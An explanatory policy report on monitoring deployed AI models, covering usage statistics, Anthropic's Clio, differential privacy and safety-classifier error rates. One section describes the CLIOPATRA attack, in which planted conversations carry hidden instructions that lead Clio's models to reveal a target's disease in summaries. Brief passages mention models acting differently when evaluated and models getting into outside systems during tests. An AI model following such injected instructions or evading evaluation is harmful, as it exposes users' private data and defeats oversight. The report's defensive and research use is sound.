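# What a monitoring interface between regulators and AI providers should expose

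## What regulators want to know and what they can see now

A monitoring interface is a standing technical and legal channel through which a government authority receives or requests information about AI models already in use. Most of the evidence about that use is stored on the servers of the company that developed the model (the provider) or of its business partners, and outsiders see little of it. An interface can provide usage statistics, counts from automated safety filters, samples of real conversations, incident reports, or access to the model and its weights (the learned numbers that make it up).

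Before release, providers test a model on selected tasks under controlled conditions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain why such tests cannot replace monitoring of real use. The same model can give different answers to the same input, and real users bring requests and situations that no laboratory reproduces. Some models can also tell when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently at other times. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, add that a model with access to other tools can gain abilities that are hard to predict.

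A regulator needs the interface to answer four questions:

1. Who uses the model, and for what?
2. Is serious misuse occurring, such as help with a weapon or with a break-in to a computer network, and how often?
3. Do the provider's safeguards work? These include the model's own refusals, the classifiers that score conversations for signs of misuse, and the closing of accounts.
4. Is the model that the public is using the one that evaluators assessed?

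Regulators want to know which model a provider is running because providers keep changing what they serve. They retrain models, rewrite the models' standing instructions and adjust the filters around them. A test result for one configuration may not hold for the next.

If 1 in 100,000 conversations were serious misuse, a hypothetical provider with 100 million conversations a week would have 1,000 such cases a week. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would show what share of use goes to programming or homework, to within about one percentage point. But it would contain an average of only 0.1 misuse cases, so about nine in ten such samples would contain none. To judge the safeguards, the regulator would need to know how many of the 1,000 cases the provider stopped, and the provider can count only the cases it noticed. Conversation counts also don't show which model produced the answers.

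### Who holds which data

Two other companies may sit between the provider and the user: the host, which runs the model on its servers, and the application developer, which builds the product people use to reach the model. One company can fill all these roles. OpenAI, for example, develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them (though it may rent the servers) and runs the application. Stein and colleagues contrast this with Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral developed and Microsoft hosts on its Azure servers for application developers to build on. In Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, users talk to OpenAI's GPT-4 through Duolingo's application.

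The data are split in the same way. A host processes every request, so it can measure how much people use a model and from which regions. An application developer knows what its product is for, which tools it gives the model and usually who its customers are. The provider may know very little if another company does the hosting. Rao and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey of what developers disclose, which found that developers learn how others use their models only if a deployer collects that information and passes it on. Usually, none of the three companies has a record of what happened after the conversation, such as whether somebody sent the fraudulent letter.

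Suppose a fraudster writes such letters through a small translation application. The host has the text but may be able to link it only to the application's account. The application developer has the fraudster's account but may not run a classifier. A regulator who approached only one of the companies would get only part of the evidence. Combining the evidence is harder because users and application developers often expect privacy from the host, although hosts may still process usage data anonymously for safety monitoring.

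### Choices in the design

An authority that sets up an interface has to decide who compiles the figures. In push reporting the company prepares the figures and sends them, and in pull reporting the authority queries the company's records itself. Push reporting requires little of the authority, but it lets the company define and count each item. Pull reporting removes some of that discretion, but it requires a technical connection, officials who can write sensible queries, and legal limits on what they may look up.

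Timing also matters, because a quarterly report can show a trend in use but can't help against an attack that is under way. For that, the authority would need a continuous feed or a rule requiring the company to notify it at once. Practitioners have not settled the question of timing. Participants in 2025 NIST workshops asked what the right cadence was, whether it should depend on events or the calendar, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

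The choice between aggregate figures and individual records is largely about privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a trade-off between privacy and granularity described by the developers of Clio, the tool Anthropic uses to analyse its users' conversations in bulk. Even with names removed, timestamps and details of what an AI agent did may be enough for a third party to work out who its user was. Aggregates reduce this risk, but nobody outside the company can then check whether a conversation counted under weapons was about a weapon.

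Companies can give regulators information routinely or only on request, and under a legal duty or by agreement. Stein and colleagues point to two British precedents. Payment companies send the Office for National Statistics regular aggregated data, and the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets that office compel businesses to answer surveys. Voluntary supply is less burdensome and easier to change, but it depends on goodwill, and most of the data will come from the most cooperative companies. Compulsion gives wider coverage but works well only if officials know what to ask for. They learn this partly by requesting a figure, analysing it and revising the request.

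An authority can combine settings. For example, it could receive monthly totals and keep the right to query individual records after an incident.

### What no provider's interface can show

Some providers publish their models' weights. When a cloud company hosts such an open-weight model, the host still has usage data. But anyone with suitable hardware can also download the weights and run the model privately, and no record of that use reaches the provider or any other company that a regulator could ask. One participant in the NIST workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." People who intend serious misuse have a reason to move to a private copy, so a fall in detected misuse at a monitored provider could mean that the safeguards deterred them or that they went elsewhere.

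Contracts with business customers create a different gap. Some forbid the provider to keep prompts and answers once the model has responded, so there is no transcript to sample or hand over. The most a regulator can get is a count from a classifier that ran during the conversation. Where logs do exist, the provider may still be unable to share them. Rao and colleagues cite work by Pratt and Tanjaya, who observe that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to enterprise customers may also block sharing.

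When another company builds an application on a model, the provider or host can see the text that goes in and out of the model. It generally cannot see which other data the application combined with that text, or what the application did with the answer. A developer could also split a task among several providers' models, and each provider would see a harmless-looking fragment.

Even a complete set of transcripts would not fully answer some of the four questions. Clio's developers acknowledge that their tool cannot definitively determine what a user intended, and a student and an attacker can type the same question about a pathogen.

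### What practitioners find missing

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, broadly surveys how far monitoring in practice falls short. It came out in March 2026 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly by having three language models propose groupings from the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the publication also gives a total of "over 250".) The literature review grew to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers then sorted workshop statements by category and by whether they described a neglected area, a known obstacle or an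 unsettled question, and the team classified excerpts from the papers in the same way.

The six categories that resulted are:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: is the service steady across its infrastructure?
- human factors: how do people and the system interact?
- security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- compliance: does it follow laws, standards and guidelines?
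- large-scale impacts: what are its wide downstream effects on people?

Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the papers did, and security less. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored, based on this difference and the many problems participants raised about them. None of the six categories specifically covers whether the model in service is the one evaluators assessed. Functionality monitoring comes closest, since it should detect drift in a system's behaviour.

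Several of the gaps affect what a regulator could ask for. Participants knew of no agreed standards for monitoring methods, and some were unsure what to measure or how to respond to an anomaly. They also lacked reliably labelled examples. Without these, a company cannot work out how often its classifiers are wrong, and a regulator who receives a count of flagged conversations cannot tell how many of them are real cases. Logs are often scattered across a system's infrastructure, which makes them hard to combine. One participant said that many organisations do not monitor for violations of their own terms of service, even where people adapt models to produce child sexual abuse material.

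Other obstacles are commercial. Monitoring is expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks. Participants said that there were few incentives to report incidents and that companies treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. One asked how anybody could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

NIST AI 800-4 records what practitioners said and wrote, and does not test any monitoring method. How often a complaint came up shows how many people had it in mind, which is weak evidence of how much it matters. The workshops and literature it draws on also predate the 2026 disclosures of AI models that got into outside computer systems during tests. It leaves open who should do the monitoring, so it does not set out what companies should send to a government.

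### What current rules make visible

Legislators have answered part of that question. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares European and American rules, through June 2026, for the most powerful models. It finds that both require developers to assess and reduce their models' risks and to publish a safety framework, often redacted, that describes how they do so. The table adds the voluntary accord that six US companies signed in September 2026.

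| Rule | What it makes visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Safety framework, model evaluations, risk assessments, reports on a wide range of incidents | AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor of general-purpose models); the public in part |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, incident reports, any use of outside evaluators, warnings from protected whistleblowers | State authorities; the public in part |
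| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53, without the whistleblower protections | State authorities; the public in part |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, incident reports, warnings from protected whistleblowers, a compulsory third-party evaluation | State authorities; the public in part |
| US accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Reports by internal control teams and by internal and external auditors | A committee of the company's own board |

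*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53, which inspired the New York and Illinois laws. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report describes this as a first step and argues that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

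These laws give regulators documents about how a company intends to manage risk and reports after something has gone wrong, but much less information about an ordinary week. Under the duties in CSIS's comparison, an authority would not routinely learn about the hypothetical provider's 1,000 misuse conversations, or how many of them the safeguards stopped, although the AI Office can ask for information and test models itself. Stein and colleagues note that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies to report metrics after release, but that duty covers high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, not general-purpose models as such.

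SB 53 and RAISE also bind only developers, and only those with annual revenue of at least $500 million and a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. When another company hosts the model, the developer must report but the host has the logs. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have put obligations on computing providers as well, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The accord goes furthest on checking whether safeguards work. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), a company should run internal controls during both training and deployment, have an internal team check them, hire an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and send the results to an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and suggested that a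 committee of about ten people would oversee the effort, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith.

Under the accord, an auditor's finding on whether the controls work goes only to the board, though it is close to what a regulator would want to read. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A legislature that did so could also require that the auditor's report go to a regulator.

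## Statistics on how models are used

The simplest data an interface can provide are aggregate figures on how many people use a model, where they are and what they use it for. Stein and colleagues listed figures that governments could start requesting, modelled on data that had proved useful in other regulated industries, and gave a use and a drawback for each.

| Figure | What a government could do with it | Drawback |
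|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of requests | Track how widespread AI is and direct research accordingly | Coarse, and a survey may do as well |
| Volume by sector of the economy | Spot over-reliance or market concentration in critical sectors | May show competitors where the gaps in the market are |
| Volume by region | Compare economic outcomes with local use of AI | The same commercial sensitivity |
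| Host's downtime, in minutes a month | Limit the harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already pushes hosts to keep it low |
| Intended use, such as therapy or screening CVs | Decide which uses need attention first | The same commercial sensitivity |
| Degree of tool use, such as web browsing | Judge how far AI could act on its own | The specific tools may be proprietary |

Hosts usually have the first four figures and application developers the last two. The list also includes anonymised chat logs, misuse statistics and incident reports, which raise different problems.

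Some of these figures are much harder to produce than others. A host can measure downtime from its own servers without revealing anything about users, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors it for payment companies. To report volume by sector, a host could look up business customers' industries in its billing records, but a nurse who uses a personal account at work would count as a consumer. Intended use is the hardest because someone has to infer it from the text of each conversation, and no team of people could read millions of messages a day.

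### How Clio turns conversations into categories

Anthropic gives this job to its own models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that sorts conversations into categories without a person reading them. Take a bakery owner who pastes in code from the shop's website and asks why the order form has stopped working. Clio would process the conversation as follows:

1. **Extract facets.** A small language model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details. It might write "fix an order form on a small business website". Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
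2. **Embed.** Another model converts that answer into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm, k-means, groups conversations whose numbers are close together. It starts with a fixed number of centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
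5. **Summarize.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in a cluster, plus some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. It too has instructions to omit private information.
6. **Audit.** A model rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score badly.

An analyst would then see a category such as "Debug web forms" and its size, but not the bakery's conversation. Clio also arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy the analyst can browse. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of processing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a large provider could afford to report such figures regularly.

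To test accuracy, Clio's developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, with known topics, and checked whether Clio could recover how the topics were distributed. It assigned 94% to the right high-level category, against 5% for random guessing. That figure applies only to topics, not to harder judgments such as whether a user was distressed or a model gave bad advice. To test privacy, the developers ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations and found no private data in the resulting clusters.

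### What the large usage studies found

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a random sample of one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of conversations, while writing, research and education each accounted for 6–10%. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about elder care.

OpenAI uses fixed labels instead of open-ended clusters. It first runs a tool that strips out identifying details, as Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) explain in *CLIOPATRA*, a paper on attacks against such systems. Five classifiers then assign labels from lists of up to 333, and OpenAI publishes only results that combine at least 100 users.

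OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises the main study to use this approach, which the company's economists carried out with David Deming of Harvard when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The sample was 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to DeepLearning.AI's *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%) made up more than three-quarters of the total. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that the share of use unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

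ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. This is a share of messages, so it doesn't show how many of the 700 million users sent such messages, or whether a few people sent a great many. It may therefore reassure a regulator worried about emotional dependence on chatbots more than it should.

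OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It includes only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves, and a separate page covers organisations.

In these studies the company chose the questions. In 2026, Anthropic instead let three outside groups write their own questions for Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports early results from about 250,000 conversations per group, all from April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that more than half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the person set the direction and Claude assisted. An Oxford group found that users tended to be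 more positive when Claude was warm, though this is a correlation and either could cause the other.

The third group was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI and compared those estimates with how long the tasks actually took. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save more time. Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, which gives some reason to trust the estimates.

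The pilot is the closest thing so far to a regulator querying a provider's data. The researchers couldn't read the conversations, so they couldn't tell when a badly worded question had put conversations in the wrong categories. They first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but people use Claude differently, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic withheld one set of answers from the Oxford group for this reason.

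Anthropic also checked every cluster before sharing it. It shared most evidence of misuse but withheld clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. These redactions covered at most 3.33% of clusters and 4.28% of conversations in any study, but a regulator would need to see those clusters to judge whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) advises against using open-ended clusters to measure how common a harm is. If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The instructions for writing descriptions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm, so sound legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai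 conversations span several topics.

Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is. An authority that wants to compare one quarter with the next should also use fixed categories and include a "none of these" option. Clusters would still be useful for discovering which categories to add.

The three pilot studies and the published results from Clio leave out a lot of use because they exclude Anthropic's business customers and everyone who reaches its models through an API, the connection that other companies' software uses. A regulator would therefore learn little from them about how hospitals or banks use the models.

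### Extracting a secret from a summary

Clio's protections are instructions, size limits and checks by other models, none of which comes with a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues chose this approach because formal guarantees are hard to apply to written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues tried to defeat these protections.

The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the person has discussed with Claude. The attacker opens accounts and sends messages that mention the known facts, so that their embeddings are close to that of the target's conversation. Each message also contains hidden instructions for Clio's first model to copy the text unchanged and for the summarizing model to state the disease in its description.

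If Clio drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, an attacker can send 49 that are likely to be grouped with the target's. Clio then publishes the cluster only if the target's conversation is in it, and the attacker can read the target's disease in the summary.

Annamalai and colleagues tried this on their own copy of Clio. They mixed 100 artificial medical conversations, one per target, into real ones from WildChat. With 1,000 WildChat conversations in the system and Claude models running it, a simple text search of the summaries identified the disease for 34% of targets, and a language model reading the same summaries identified it for 39%. Guessing from the known facts alone was correct for 22%.

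An attacker who guesses only when a summary names a disease gets fewer answers but more reliable ones. When the attacker knew five symptoms, this method revealed the disease for 26% of targets with 1,000 conversations in the system, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000, and every answer was right. Across four families of models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 clusters, and Clio's privacy auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, on the grounds that age, gender and common symptoms don't identify anyone.

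Anthropic considers the attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. It reveals the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to send the messages or what the researchers were studying. The messages would also have to be selected at random from a very large volume of traffic and then pass a staff review. Anthropic had a privacy team at Imperial College London attack the pilot's data for two weeks, and the team could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who plants conversations, and that a researcher on such a study, or someone who knows one, could know its design in advance.

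Regular reporting to a government would weaken part of Anthropic's defence, because an attacker could plan around a quarterly return's known period and questions. Fixed labels would help, because a summarizing model that writes no free text cannot be tricked into naming a disease. Annamalai and colleagues agree but note that counts can leak too. An attacker could add accounts to a small category until it passed the 100-user minimum, then subtract them from the published figure. They did not test this on OpenAI's system, or on similar ones at Google and Microsoft that they think are also vulnerable.

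Counts can leak private information even without an attacker. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out by subtraction that it contains one conversation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of subtraction by adding random noise to each figure before release. Formally, take two sets of data, D and D′, that are identical except that one includes a particular person and the other does not. A method M for producing statistics is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S,

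P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. With ε = 1, including a person can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity divided by ε, where the sensitivity is the most that one person can change the count. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale. When ε is 1, it is about 1.4 if each user contributes at most one conversation, and about 141 if each may contribute up to 100.

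| Most conversations one user may contribute | Standard deviation of noise | As a share of a count of 50 | As a share of a count of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.8% | 0.00007% |
| 100 | 141 | 283% | 0.007% |

Noise of 141 makes no practical difference to a country's count of programming conversations, but it would obscure a count of 50. A provider could reduce the noise by counting users instead of conversations, since each person then changes the count by at most one. It could also cap how many conversations it counts per user, though this would understate heavy use.

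Privacy loss adds up across reports, so how often the provider reports also matters. If it reports a weekly count at ε = 1, a person who appears in all 52 counts is guaranteed only ε = 52 over the year, which is almost no guarantee. Reporting less often or adding more noise to each count would lower the total.

Written summaries are harder to protect than counts. URANIA, a system by Liu and colleagues, applies differential privacy to a pipeline like Clio's. Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on it at two very weak privacy settings, ε = 25 and ε = 50. At ε = 25, the formal limit allows one conversation to make a result up to about 72 billion times as likely. The noise still hindered the attack by sometimes putting an unrelated disease into a summary. With Claude models, only 48% of the diseases the attacker extracted were correct, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, 65% were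 correct with Claude models and 100% with one other model family.

URANIA's summaries are also less useful, even at weak privacy settings. For example, they cover fewer topics. URANIA's privacy guarantee applies to a single conversation, so it is weaker for someone with many conversations in the data. With 100 conversations, the guaranteed ε is 100 times larger.

An authority therefore has to decide where to add the noise. If the provider adds it before sending the figures, officials never see exact small counts. If the authority adds it before publication, officials can work with exact figures, but users have to trust those officials to keep the data safe.

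### The provider's own use of its models

A provider's own employees and automated systems also use its models, but usage studies of the public's accounts do not cover this internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why it could matter more than an ordinary customer's use. Models inside a company may run with fewer safeguards, some can change the company's code or start training runs, and they may help build the next model. Users, researchers and journalists notice problems in released models, but nobody outside the company can observe a model that is only used internally.

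Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill treated such use as of January 2026.

SB 53 and RAISE require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word, so it is unclear when the requirement applies. The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would ban only non-compliant release to outsiders, so the ban would not cover a model that its developer never released.

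Assessments also go out of date. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. Each change may look minor, and both the European and the state rules largely let the company decide which changes are big enough to report.

Regulators' access to information also has gaps. SB 53 and RAISE require confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but not the evaluation data behind them. In Europe, a company must submit the detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. The federal bill would let officials request code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

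*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would fill part of this gap. It adapts the reports that listed US companies file with the securities regulator. Developers would disclose figures every quarter on how far they have automated their AI research, and would report any material change between quarters within four business days. The duty would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

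The main figure is the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. ARI prefers figures that an auditor can check, with companies' own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' time the AI replaced, only as a supplement. Each filing would also give the share of the AI's output that a person examined, and state whether reviewers had enough time and information to judge it.

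If autonomous work rose from 20% to 60% of research computing in two quarters while human review fell from 10% of outputs to 1%, officials would know that the company's oversight was weakening. They could then order an examination.

These figures describe machines and staff, so no noise has to be added to protect the public's conversations. But a rival who saw them would learn how a company does its research. ARI proposes keeping the filings confidential and publishing aggregate reports, with public summaries from individual companies only on safety, evaluation and oversight. The proposal is not law, but it was part of the discussion in Washington in October 2026, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described it. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's dealings with developers.

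### Rare misuse

Totals are good evidence of how far AI has spread and how its use is changing. The samples are large enough that noise could not plausibly hide the swing towards personal use of ChatGPT. Totals can also show dependence on a host. If hospitals' use of one host doubled, a regulator could consider this increase alongside the host's downtime to judge how disruptive an outage would be.

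These statistics are poor evidence of rare, severe misuse. At the rate of 1 in 100,000 from the earlier example, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain two or three cases. Clio would drop a cluster that small or fold the cases into a larger one. A sample would need five million conversations to contain about 50 cases, and these might still fall into different clusters, since a request about a pathogen has little in common with one about breaking into a bank. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as one case of extreme misuse.

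More data would not remove the conflict with privacy, because differential privacy makes the results almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. It protects the only user who asks for help with a weapon as much as it protects a patient who asks about a diagnosis.

Anthropic's safety staff get around this by switching off privacy protections in Clio when they look for abuse. Clio then keeps small clusters, skips the privacy audit and lets a few authorised people trace results to accounts. The staff found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam this way. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did. A person acting alone leaves no such pattern, so the provider has to check individual conversations to catch them.

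## Counts from safety classifiers

Providers use classifiers to score each conversation for a category of harm, such as weapons misuse or self-harm. They could share weekly counts of the results through the interface without any conversation leaving the company. A classifier can run on all traffic, so it can catch rare cases that a small sample would miss. But most of the conversations it flags may be harmless.

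### From a score to a decision

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help getting into a company's network, and a classifier scores the conversation 85 out of 100. If the provider's threshold is 80, the system flags the conversation. The provider may then block the answer, have an employee read the conversation, ban the account or refer the user to the police. Blocked answers will usually far outnumber referrals, so a regulator has to know which action a figure counts.

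Running an accurate classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so some providers screen in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activity as it writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic could truthfully report either number as a hit rate, although the first is about 110 times the second.

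Providers often choose the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes one procedure. The researchers score the user's requests and the model's help separately, and each has its own threshold. They subtract the matching threshold from each score, and the largest result in a conversation is its overall score. They run the classifier on harmless test conversations and move both thresholds together until it flags no more than a chosen share of them.

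Even this does not always hit the target exactly. If a classifier gives only whole-number scores, many conversations get the same score, so raising the threshold by one point might cut false alarms from 0.3% to 0.04%, with no setting that gives a rate in between.

When misuse is rare, the hit rate therefore mostly reflects the false-alarm rate that the provider picked.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

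Three figures describe how well a classifier works. Recall is the share of true cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

The hypothetical provider from earlier has 100 million conversations a week, of which 1,000 are serious misuse. Give it a classifier with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

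| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |
| Total | 100,899 | 99,899,101 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that false flags far outnumber correct ones. Of the 100,899 conversations it flags, only 900 are real cases, a precision of 0.9%.

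Now suppose misuse halves, to 500 conversations a week. The classifier catches 450 of them and still flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, so the hit rate falls from 0.1009% to 0.1004%. A regulator watching the hit rate would almost certainly miss the change. The regulator could also mistake a rise in false positives for a rise in misuse. If more students asked about chemistry before their exams and the false-positive rate rose to 0.11%, the number of flagged conversations would go up by about 10,000.

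A single accuracy score can also hide the problem. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) is a benchmark that uses artificial company records to test whether language models can spot employees who are a security threat. Two of the models tested had the same F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, of 0.80 for their verdicts. One had a false-positive rate of 2.1% in its initial screening and escalated three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and escalated 41.

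### Correcting the hit rate

If a regulator knows a classifier's error rates, it can in principle work back from the hit rate to the true amount of misuse. The calculation uses specificity, the share of harmless cases that the classifier correctly leaves alone, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. Flagged conversations are either real cases the classifier caught or harmless ones it got wrong:

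hit rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for prevalence, the true share of misuse, gives

prevalence = (hit rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for medical tests. For the hypothetical provider, the numerator is 0.00100899 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00000899, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.899. Dividing them gives the correct rate of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

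The estimate is very sensitive to errors in specificity because the formula's numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the provider believed its specificity was 99.901% when it was really 99.9%, an error of 0.001 percentage points, the estimate would more than double, from 1,000 cases a week to about 2,110. If it believed the figure was 99.899%, the formula would give a negative number of cases. Errors in recall change the estimate much less. If the provider assumed recall was 80% when it was really 90%, it would estimate about 1,125 cases.

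No provider could easily measure specificity that precisely. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.001 percentage points, a provider would need about 10 million conversations known to be harmless. It couldn't assume that ordinary traffic was harmless, because it is trying to measure the misuse in that traffic.

Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If staff read 10,000 of the 100,899, they would expect to find about 89 real cases. Allowing for chance, they could conclude that precision was between about 0.7% and 1.1%, and that the classifier had caught between about 700 and 1,100 cases that week. If misuse then halved, they would expect to find about 45 cases in the next 10,000, a clear drop even though the hit rate would barely change.

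A count of flags reveals little about anyone, but measuring precision would intrude on people's privacy, because the staff would have to read about 9,900 conversations from people who had done nothing wrong.

### What companies publish

The best-known published rates concern users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often conversations showed signs of three problems:

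| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of OpenAI's usage study, so 0.15% would be about a million people. The share of users is higher than the share of messages because a single message puts a user in the count. The definitions in the first row also differ. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

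OpenAI says in a footnote that it must accept some false positives to get useful recall, but it does not publish the precision or recall behind these estimates. If its method wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, about two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The correction formula would work much better here than for weapons misuse, because the condition is more common. With 90% recall and 99.9% specificity, an error of 0.001 percentage points in specificity would change the estimate by only about 2%.

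It is also unclear how well people could settle the doubtful cases. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in such conversations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. They were judging replies rather than users' states of mind, but reviewers who check flags could disagree similarly.

OpenAI warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these, because its definitions and methods will change. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledges that its systems had sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe it was, and says it is also adjusting the thresholds. That adjustment would raise the hit rate even if users' behavior did not change.

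Anthropic's published refusal rates depend heavily on the test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first version of its weapons safeguard increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is about 19 conversations, so chance alone could have put the figure anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. Cunningham and colleagues compare this figure with 0.05% for their new system. But they also report a rate of 0.073% on production traffic for a system of the older design, with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the public WildChat collection. Most of the apparent improvement since 2025 could therefore come from different thresholds and traffic.

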